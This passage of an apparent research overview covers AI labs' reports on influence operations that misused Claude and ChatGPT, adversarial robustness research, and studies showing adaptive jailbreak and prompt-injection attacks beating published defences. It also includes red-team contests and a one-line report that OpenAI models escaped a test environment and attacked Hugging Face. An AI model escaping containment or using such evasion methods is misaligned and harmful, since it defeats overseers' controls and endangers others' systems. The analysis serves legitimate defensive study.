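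Anthropic says it stopped the network early, before it could build a real audience. Most of the articles drew little engagement, which supports the claim about the audience. "Early" is more doubtful, because the network had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The report covers operations that Anthropic stopped from December 2025 onwards, so at least eleven weeks passed between the first signs and the ban. Those signs appeared on public websites, where an investigator without access to Claude could have found them. Anthropic does not say what the new detection looks for or whether it has caught anyone since. Keeping the details secret makes sense, because operators could use them to avoid detection, but outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the safeguard improved.

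Anthropic's report describes nine influence operations. The company found seven through its own detection or investigations. It found the other two through tips, one from OpenAI about the Kenyan case and one from the research project All Eyes on Wagner about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators rarely know what an operation was trying to achieve, so they cannot easily judge whether it succeeded. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed rating operations by how far their material travels, which anyone can observe. There are six categories:

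- **Category One:** The material stays in one community on one platform. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI gave this rating to two Chinese campaigns about data centres, tariffs and technology. The report also mentions posts on several platforms, which would normally mean at least Category Two.
- **Category Two:** The material reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform. Anthropic put LKM's network here.
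- **Category Three:** The material reaches several communities on several platforms. OpenAI put the Russian content farm "Fish Food" at the top of this category in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).
- **Category Four:** Mainstream media pick up the material. OpenAI put "Trolling Stone", a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, at the low end.
- **Category Five:** Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify the material. In October 2026 OpenAI gave this rating for the first time, to a Russian operation in Latin America, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported.
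- **Category Six:** The operation triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

A few successes can determine an operation's rating. Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but the operation reached Category Four because regional news sites published some of its articles. Ratings can also change as investigators learn more. OpenAI first put a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the operators had probably used technical flaws to add content without the sites' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

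Fish Food offers a rare comparison of posts from a single prompt. ChatGPT wrote seven tweets, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. One got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and another got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. The sample is small, but it fits Nimmo's 2024 remark to NPR, carried by LAist, that such operations had new technology but still struggled to fool people.

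The scale measures how far material spreads, which is weak evidence of whether it changed anyone's mind. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that a rigorous assessment has to compare people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the operation. That is the right test of persuasion, but investigators can seldom run it before they have to decide on a ban.

A more practical problem is that some operations do not need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that also covers personal conversations with AI and gradual relationship-building in a community. Anthropic had called for such new measures in April 2025.

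In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, people it linked to the Iranian exile opposition group MEK had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style. Claude then held live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The operators also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran and sorted targets by details such as arrest history. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, the same as LKM's little-read news sites, although such profiling could put people in Iran in serious danger.

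Some researchers also suspect that a lab's investigators have reason to play down the harm. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told Zakrzewski that Nimmo "has certain incentives to downplay the impact" because he works for a corporation. Nimmo replied that he used a scale he had developed before the 2020 election, when he was at Graphika. A scale that old wouldn't have been designed to suit OpenAI, but the company's staff still decide what evidence to look for and which category fits. Nimmo also had access to Facebook data as part of his wider research, and Google, Facebook and Twitter funded Brookings, the think tank that published the scale. Brookings says donations did not influence its findings.

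OpenAI's reports from October 2026 weaken the suspicion that the company plays down harm, since it used them to announce its first Category Five. The Russians behind one operation, "Dark Clark", mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. They ran a front organisation that presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

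The reports to the superior showed OpenAI details of the operation that a social platform would rarely see. But people reporting to a boss may exaggerate their success, so OpenAI also looked for evidence of impact elsewhere. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that OpenAI found stories in established media seemed to reach more people than posts from fake accounts.

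### What the reports count

OpenAI's reports usually describe each operation under the headings "actor", "behavior", "completions" (what the model wrote) and "impact". Anthropic gives each group a code number and lists the main findings, how the group used Claude and what Anthropic did about it. These formats explain individual cases well but give little information about how common such cases are.

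OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between early 2024, when it began reporting, and October 2025, according to WPTV's *Evolution not revolution*. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI for tasks such as writing malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

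These counts are hard to compare because one person or operation can use several accounts. A single operator in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn to produce fake news. The labs also don't report how many operations they miss. A rise in the number of banned networks may be due to more misuse or more investigators. Removal counts on platforms were uninformative for the same reason.

Anthropic also publishes total numbers of banned accounts and appeals, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes. Those totals cover every kind of violation, so they do not show how often people use Claude for influence operations or fraud. Anthropic says that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Such cases can show what is possible, but a reader cannot use them to estimate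 how common AI-assisted fraud is.

Fraud is especially hard to measure, because the damage happens in private messages and bank transfers. OpenAI divides scams into three stages, which it calls the ping (making contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money). In a scam it named "Date Bait", social media ads led Indonesian men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human scammers then used ChatGPT to help them press the men to pay for a series of invented "missions". The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports listing how much they hoped to take from each victim.

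Those inputs suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify the figures. It had better evidence for a second scam, in which fake lawyers offered to recover money people had lost to earlier scams. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public warnings, though OpenAI still could not confirm how much the victims had lost.

A lab also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. In mid-October 2025 someone with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT only because the same user came back about two weeks later and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign seems to have achieved little.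 The most popular meme OpenAI found on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108 views, and the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

Operators also return after a ban. OpenAI first exposed Stop News in October 2024, and by 2025 the group was using ChatGPT again, to write video scripts and prompts for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could not identify the generators.

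Investigators can uncover an influence operation from a small part of it. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes how social media posts generated by ChatGPT led OpenAI's investigators to the website of the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts in Israel. They checked 36 of its articles and found that the site had copied 34 from elsewhere. ChatGPT had written none of the site's articles, so a search limited to OpenAI's own service would have missed the centre of the operation.

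Companies also pass leads to each other. Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed a Russian operation in Africa, where news sites ran articles under the name of an apparently invented academic. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan campaign concerned people who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban, and it led Anthropic to a Claude account. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

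These exchanges make it harder for a banned user to move from one lab's service to another. They are less useful against operators who run models on their own computers, because no company can ban them from those models. The Chinese user's reports, for example, described locally installed copies of DeepSeek and Qwen.

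## Aleksander Madry's robustness group at OpenAI

Robustness researchers try to build models that behave correctly even when someone is trying to make them fail, whereas investigators usually catch misuse after it has begun. Aleksander Madry's group at MIT worked on robustness for years before he joined OpenAI in 2023. He set up a team there to assess catastrophic risks. At least two of his former doctoral students also joined the company, and one of them, Saachi Jain, was its head of safety by August 2026.

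### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training searches for the model parameters that give the lowest average error on a set of examples. It makes no allowance for someone altering the input later. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the attacker into the goal of training:

$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

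$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\, W(\theta, x, y)$$

- *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- *x* is an input such as a photograph, and *y* is its correct label.
- *D* is the population that the examples come from, and *E* means the average over it.
- *δ* is the change the attacker makes to the input, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may choose from.
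- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
- *W* is the worst-case loss, the highest that the attacker can cause on one example.

The attacker tries to reach *W* by finding the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the defender tries to choose parameters that keep *W* low on average.

For images, Madry and his co-authors let the attacker change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, *ε*. A person still sees the same picture, so the correct label stays the same. If a model's loss stays low for every change in *S*, the set of allowed changes, no attack within those limits can fool it, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Earlier work had mostly focused on particular attacks and defences.

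Finding the exact maximum is impractical because the loss has many separate peaks, so the group approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random permitted change and takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, it brings any pixel changed beyond the limit back to that limit. The model then trains on the altered image with its correct label. Goodfellow's method, which produced the panda example, takes a single large step instead. Networks trained against that method had no resistance to PGD when the permitted changes were large.

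The researchers tested whether PGD came close to the true maximum loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images but with very similar losses. The researchers took this as evidence that a network that withstood PGD would withstand any gradient-based attack, though they conceded that isolated changes with much higher loss might exist.

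On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, an ordinarily trained network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly, while a network with min-max training classified 87.3% correctly. The min-max network's accuracy fell to 45.8% when an attacker with full access to it could shift each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Robustness was easier to achieve on handwritten digits. A one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy on them from 99.2% to 6.4%, whereas the min-max network kept 89.3% against the strongest attack in the tests.

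The method also needed large networks. A small network trained against PGD put every image in the same class. Madry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". They published their code and invited other researchers to attack their networks.

### Madry and his students at OpenAI

In December 2023, The Information reported that OpenAI had given up looking for a successor to Dave Willner as head of trust and safety and was replacing the division with three teams, according to The Verge's *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Superalignment on aligning AI more capable than people, and Preparedness on safety assessments of the underlying models.

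Madry led Preparedness. His biography, quoted in CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, described its task as "tracking, evaluating, forecasting, and helping protect against catastrophic risks" from the most advanced models. Preparedness evaluations measure how much harm a model could help someone do, whereas robustness tests measure how easily someone can get past its safeguards. A model that was very good at hacking would concern Preparedness even if it refused every malicious request. Both consider the worst case, but that similarity is too general to show that Madry brought a method with him.

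Madry led OpenAI's Preparedness team for less than a year. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to fundamental research on reasoning, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The company told staff he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", although Palazzolo thought the new job looked much less prominent. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng took over Preparedness, according to Reuters (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the handover as part of "unifying our safety work", Verdict reported. Madry later left OpenAI for a venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*.

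Candela also left the role, and in December 2025 Altman was publicly looking for a new head of preparedness (Fortune, 2025). Through these changes, OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework, which it uses to rate dangerous capabilities. In September 2026, the company used it in *Path to Astra* to give a model its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them with little human direction.

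Jain writes on her home page that Madry supervised her PhD and that she leads OpenAI's safety training team. The team's research includes teaching models to reason about safety and studying deception by models. Her doctoral work only partly overlapped with attack research. She co-wrote a paper on certified defences against attacks that alter one patch of an image, but many of her other papers are about biases and finding situations where a model fails.

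Hadi Salman has the stronger background in robustness, which he studied for two years at Microsoft Research before his PhD under Madry. However, he says on his own page that he works on advancing large language models at OpenAI. Not every robustness researcher at a lab should therefore be counted as an addition to its safeguards.

Kai Xiao, a co-author of OpenAI's paper on extra reasoning, may be a third member of the group. In *Robust ML*, a set of slides that cites work up to 2023, Madry lists a Xiao among his co-authors on a 2021 paper.

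### Ranking instructions

OpenAI published three papers between April 2024 and January 2025 on how to make a model behave well under attack, the broad problem Madry's group had worked on.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) addresses attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or other material that a model reads. The paper compares language models to an operating system that runs every command with full privileges, because a stranger's text carries as much authority with the model as the developer's. Computer security solved similar problems by giving different sources different privileges. The paper proposes doing the same for language models, so that they defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict.

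To teach this, OpenAI made synthetic examples of conflicts between three levels of instruction and trained GPT-3.5 on them, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). The trained model resisted attacks much better, including some types missing from its training data.

Training on invented attacks resembles min-max training. But an attacker can word a conflicting instruction in any way, so good results on the invented attacks do not guarantee that the model will handle a new one.

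The 2026 paper extends the ranking to five levels. Most earlier training methods penalised a model no more for letting a web page override a platform's safety rule than for making a trivial error. The new method penalises violations more heavily when they override higher levels. Even so, the paper describes prompt injection as a weakness documented in nearly every setting where companies use language models.

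### Reasoning about the rules

In deliberative alignment, the second line of work, a model learns the text of OpenAI's safety policies and reasons about them before it answers. The researchers first give a model the relevant policy and have it write its reasoning and an answer. Another model scores the results against the policy, and the highest-scoring ones become training examples. The researchers leave the policy text out of these examples, so the trained model has to recall the rules. They then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that comply with the policy.

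Jain is one of the paper's 15 authors, according to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), but Madry is not. Another is Andrea Vallone, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 post on using GPT-4 as a moderator. That method also had a model apply a written policy and explain its decisions. Deliberative alignment, which has no attacker searching for the worst input, therefore resembles trust and safety practice more than it does min-max training, even though one of Madry's students helped develop it.

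It still helped against attackers. In the talk *Paradigms and Robustness*, a jailbreak researcher who joined the team behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, gave two reasons why jailbreaks work. A model learns several goals in training, such as following instructions and staying safe, and an attacker can make them conflict. Safety training also covers a much narrower range of text than the model's original training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual format but fail to refuse it.

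A model that can think before answering has a chance to notice the problem. The speaker reported that o1 models resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, an earlier model without such reasoning, on a public benchmark and in OpenAI's red-teaming tests. The speaker also said that earlier work on attacks and robustness was one reason for joining the o1 team, but nothing in the talk connects the speaker to Madry's group.

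Reasoning does not help much when the policy itself is unclear. The speaker gave the example of a question about how people did something dangerous in the past. OpenAI has to decide at what point the history becomes practical help, and more reasoning cannot settle that if nobody has written down a rule. Trust and safety policy teams normally write such rules.

The 2026 study of deliberative alignment identifies another limit. It traces some of the unsafe behaviour of models trained this way to their base model, and proposes a correction applied when the model answers.

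### More time to think

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let o1-preview and o1-mini spend more computation on reasoning and measured how often various attacks succeeded. In many cases the success rate approached zero as the models reasoned for longer, though there were important exceptions. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks, and the models did not need to know what kind of attack to expect.

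This approach is almost the reverse of Madry's min-max training, because the model does the extra computation when a request arrives. Min-max training happens beforehand and requires the defender to specify the attacks in advance.

The paper is also poor evidence that Madry's group changed OpenAI's agenda. He did not co-write it, and OpenAI was interested in the subject before he arrived. Wojciech Zaremba, the 2025 paper's lead author, and Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI, and both co-wrote a 2013 paper on adversarial examples that Madry and colleagues cite. Sutskever later co-led Superalignment. OpenAI had moved Madry to reasoning research six months before the 2025 paper came out, so he may have contributed to the models it tested, but the author list does not show that.

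Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also became more robust when they reasoned for longer. But when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Extra reasoning is therefore a better defence when a company hides it.

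*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust. The proposed explanation is that a model can reason well about an attacked input only if its parts resemble something in the training data. Extra reasoning therefore helps more after a model has been trained, or even lightly fine-tuned, on attacked data. On this evidence, longer reasoning complements adversarial training.

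In an undated Safety Systems job advertisement, *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training*, OpenAI asks for at least four years' experience in AI safety, especially in areas such as adversarial training, robustness and fairness. The researcher would work with trust and safety, legal and policy staff. The advertisement is good evidence that OpenAI wanted adversarial machine learning skills, but it does not show that Madry or his students were the reason.

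### The bound that stayed behind

OpenAI's three papers have no equivalent of *S*, the precisely defined set of small changes that Madry's guarantee depended on. The idea is hard to transfer from images to text. A photograph of a frog still looks like a frog after each pixel shifts slightly. But adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a complete rewrite can preserve it, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of whether the right answer should change.

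A person attempting a jailbreak also has no reason to keep the changes small. They can replace the whole prompt, add a long story around it or spread the request over several messages. If *S* includes every possible prompt, nobody can search it thoroughly, and low loss on the prompts that researchers have tried does not guarantee low loss on the rest. OpenAI could still measure attack success rates, but only for particular attacks on particular models.

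Madry had come to doubt the bounded approach even for images. In his slides, he wrote that researchers had made "a lot of progress" on it, but asked whether it should be the way to approach robustness at all. He saw the main difficulty as "lack of proper specification". Images from a camera in the real world change with the weather and time of day, and a limit on each pixel does not describe those changes. He doubted that anyone could list all such changes, and added that having to do so goes against the purpose of machine learning.

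His alternative was "Monitoring (& auditing)—not certification". He wanted tools that help people find and correct a model's problems. One of his examples came from Jain's doctoral research, which looked for consistent patterns in a classifier's mistakes. A model might recognise cats indoors but often fail on cats outside, and a developer who knows this can collect better training data.

The slides cite work from 2023, so Madry had moved away from formal guarantees around the time he joined OpenAI or soon afterwards. OpenAI therefore did not simply hire a specialist in bounded perturbations and then ignore his method. Jain's training was also closer to finding and fixing failures than to proving that none exist.

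OpenAI's current approach fits this later view. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes "defense in depth", with sandboxes (closed environments for testing models), alignment training, blocking safeguards and monitoring. But security engineers and trust and safety teams also use several layers of protection and watch for failures, so the resemblance is weak evidence of who influenced OpenAI.

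### Safety Systems merges with research

Lilian Weng, who co-wrote the post on GPT-4 as a moderator, led Safety Systems until she left in 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines Lab. Johannes Heidecke succeeded her. He had joined OpenAI as an AI safety analyst in 2021, according to *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026). He also co-wrote the deliberative alignment paper and the paper on extra reasoning.

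Heidecke's own departure became public in July 2026, as OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Jain became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Mia Glaese, who also co-wrote both papers. Glaese's job grew from research and alignment to all of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

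Chen argued that the merger would give safety staff earlier and more direct influence on models, products and launches. Deliberative alignment gives this argument some support, since it changes how a model learns and would be difficult to add just before release. Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The merger was the second of its kind in less than two years. OpenAI had also disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 and two other safety teams after that.

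The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work among existing teams, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run the team, moved to work on self-improving AI. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

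OpenAI told TNW on 18 August that it had not disbanded the team. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, separate leaders now handle separate risks, and the main dispute is whether the result is still a team. Specialists who work beside the engineers may understand a model better, but it is harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible for judging its overall risk.

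In early August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its next model, because of the hacking abilities that later led to its Critical rating. So the company could still hold back a model after the reorganisation. But OpenAI did not say who made the decision, and the Preparedness team may have done much of the assessment before the end of July.

OpenAI also lost experienced people in the reorganisation. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the heads of ethics and safety and the chief futurist among the other departures.

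In its August statement, OpenAI called Jain head of safety, without the word "interim", and put her in charge of the risk assessments that her doctoral supervisor's team had begun in 2023. The July memo placed her under Glaese, who also runs research.

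## Attack researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

While Madry's group tried to build models that withstand attacks, Nicholas Carlini made his name by breaking such defences. He joined Google Brain after finishing his PhD in 2018. In March 2025 he left its successor, Google DeepMind, for a research job at Anthropic. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and chairs the committee that can stop its releases. In June 2026 Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, co-founders of the security company Virtue AI, along with part of their staff.

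### Carlini's reasons for leaving DeepMind

Carlini wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that he left DeepMind mainly because of its approach to publication. He thinks research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that scientific papers should not be polished like press releases or hedged like legal briefs. He wrote that DeepMind's leadership did not share these beliefs and that getting papers approved had become much harder since he arrived. He said he had managed to publish only because he was willing to "just force my way through". He kept the details of his complaints private, so outsiders cannot check them.

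He briefly considered a university post and also considered starting a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders. He chose Anthropic mainly because a company that trains large models would let him influence their design before release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and a company job was easier to leave than a nonprofit that had taken donors' money. He committed to only a year.

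Before deciding, Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior researchers. They told him that the company publishes its safety research because safety should not be a competitive advantage. He was still wary ("Never trust a company completely"). He also admitted that he had received assurances that another recruit might not get, so his case is weak evidence of how freely Anthropic's other researchers can publish.

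Carlini's later work goes well beyond jailbreaks. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2026) links to a November 2025 essay about malware that could search a victim's files for secrets and write a personal blackmail letter. In February 2026, Carlini described how a team of Claude models had built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. These projects explore what models can do and how criminals might use them, but neither is a safeguard.

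Carlini was still at Anthropic in June 2026, three months after his year there ended. That month he was due to meet the US Commerce Department with Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, and Dave Orr, its head of Safeguards, according to an Axios report that Willison quotes. The US government had restricted Anthropic's newest models over what the company called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The plan to include him suggests that Anthropic relied on him as an expert on its safeguards, whatever his formal position.

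### Testing defences against an attacker who knows them

Carlini brought a strict norm from adversarial machine learning. Under this norm, a defence counts only if it survives an adaptive attack, one designed to beat that particular defence. The evidence for this norm comes mostly from studies in which researchers tried to break other people's published defences.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences for image classifiers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They chose the nine whose inventors claimed security against an attacker with full access to the network but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on gradient masking, which made them look stronger than they were when their inventors tested them with standard attacks.

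After that study, researchers began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Madry and colleagues (2020) still got past thirteen defences that their inventors had tested this way, all from three leading conferences. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each one needs careful tuning to its target. An inventor who hopes a defence will work may also stop attacking it too soon.

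The largest study of this kind on language models appeared seven months after Carlini's move. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used automated methods that repeatedly revise an attack based on the model's response, and ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

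| Type of defence | Name | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that stress the user's real task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| An automatically tuned safety prompt | RPO | 96% and 98%, by two methods |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
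| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden tests that the attacker supposedly does not know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually because they had tested against a fixed list of old attacks. On one standard list, attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2%.

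The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues generally tested each one on the benchmark its inventors had used. They also chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, so their results show that a skilled attacker can beat these defences but not how often an ordinary user would.

Tests of MELON provide a rare measure of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions anyway. The attack worked 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this check and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it, so most of the attack's success did not depend on knowing the defence.

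Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of training on examples of attacks to early results on images, where training against a fixed set of altered pictures also failed against new attacks. They say that only min-max training, the approach Madry's group studied, has given meaningful robustness. It generates new attacks as the model learns. They add that the robustness extends only to the kinds of attack used in training.

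People did better than the automated methods. On a selection of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest participants succeeded in every one. A scenario counted as a success for the participants if any of them found a way through, as the 2019 evaluation guide recommended. With images, by contrast, simple algorithms had found attacks much more reliably than people could.

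Six of the study's 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Carlini, at Anthropic. Kai Xiao, who had also worked on OpenAI's study of extra reasoning, helped organise the collaboration. Carlini and OpenAI's Milad Nasr proposed testing defences with reinforcement learning, and three of the DeepMind researchers independently suggested something similar. Carlini's move therefore explains only part of how the norm spread to several labs. Model Armor, one of the broken filters, is a Google product, so DeepMind still allowed its researchers to publish at least some unflattering findings after Carlini left.

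### Gray Swan's contests

Kolter and Carlini worked together on *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) before either joined an AI lab's safety effort. The paper showed that a computer can search for jailbreaks automatically and that a jailbreak found on one model often works on others. Nasr and colleagues put the search at 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries for one short piece of text.

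Kolter also co-founded the AI security company Gray Swan and is its chief technical adviser, according to Datadog's 2025 speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*. The company runs an online arena where people compete for money by making AI systems break their rules.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a large contest that tested agents, which are models that can act through tools such as databases and email. The organisers set up 44 realistic scenarios for 22 agents. In one example, a participant used several messages to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

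That is a success rate of about 3%, but a person who wants someone's medical records can try many times and needs to succeed only once. The organisers turned the most effective attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all broke the rules for most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. An attack success rate therefore means little without knowing how many attempts the attacker gets.

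In the contest, an agent's robustness also had little connection to its size, its general ability or the computation it spent on reasoning. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that its o1 models usually resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer, because OpenAI varied the reasoning time of the same models, while the contest compared models that also differed in their training.

Gray Swan has since made such contests routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of a prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. The partners included British and American government institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants tried to make agents cause irreversible damage, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. Reflection and other labs also sponsored a three-week contest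 with large prizes for attacks on agent software already in use.

OpenAI now tests its models with both old and new attacks. It says in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that it checked the model's resistance to jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which the model withstood, and also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The first test alone would have the weakness that Nasr and colleagues found in fixed lists, while the second is much closer to their norm. In the overview, OpenAI calls Astra "significantly more robust" than its predecessor but gives no attack success rates, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was.

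### Is the attacker too strong?

One objection to the norm is that it rewards people for breaking things. A critic needs only one working attack to show that a defense has failed, even if the defense is a partial improvement. Attacks failed against PIGuard in 29% of cases and against three other filters in fewer than 10%, yet by this standard all four are broken. The field's record gives the objection some support. In a 2024 talk that Willison quotes, Carlini said that researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made "very very very limited progress" on one small problem.

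Nasr and colleagues reply that they want more rigorous testing to make reliable defences more likely. Weak tests let companies deploy defences that only appear to work, which the researchers consider more dangerous than publishing the attacks. They ask people who invent defences to spend time trying to break them and to make it easy for others to try. They also call filters useful, within limits, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

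The division between researchers who break defences and those who build them is also less sharp than the objection suggests. OpenAI credits Kolter with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, and he co-wrote the paper that introduced Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve defences broken in the 2025 study. Madry invented min-max training and also helped break thirteen defences in 2020. Even so, the 2025 study does not offer a defence of its own.

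A second objection is that the tests were unrealistic. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power. In some tests the attackers could inspect the model's internals, and in others they saw a filter's confidence score after every attempt. Customers of a chat service usually see neither and may lose their accounts after a few suspicious requests. The influence operators whom Anthropic caught reworded their requests or negotiated with Claude rather than training an attack model.

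The reply is that the study tests whether a defence works, and how much computation an attacker needs to beat it is a separate question. Cryptographers also rely on limits to an attacker's computing power, but breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone can manage. A defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break within a day doesn't offer that protection.

The results from weaker attackers are a better answer to the objection that the attacker was unrealistically strong. Contest participants had limited information about the systems and limited feedback, yet they broke every scenario they tried. MELON usually failed even when the attacker knew nothing about it.

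The evidence is less decisive for a whole service, because the researchers' main results come from testing each defence in isolation. They report that combining several filters did not stop their attacks either, but they did not test account bans or human investigators, which can make repeated attempts harder. A single successful attack on a safeguard against help with biological weapons could be disastrous, so it makes sense to assume the attacker is a patient expert. Against everyday fraud, a filter that stops most careless users may be worth having even if an expert can beat it. The goal of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which is mainly to prevent universal jailbreaks, falls between these two.

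### What Kolter's committee can stop

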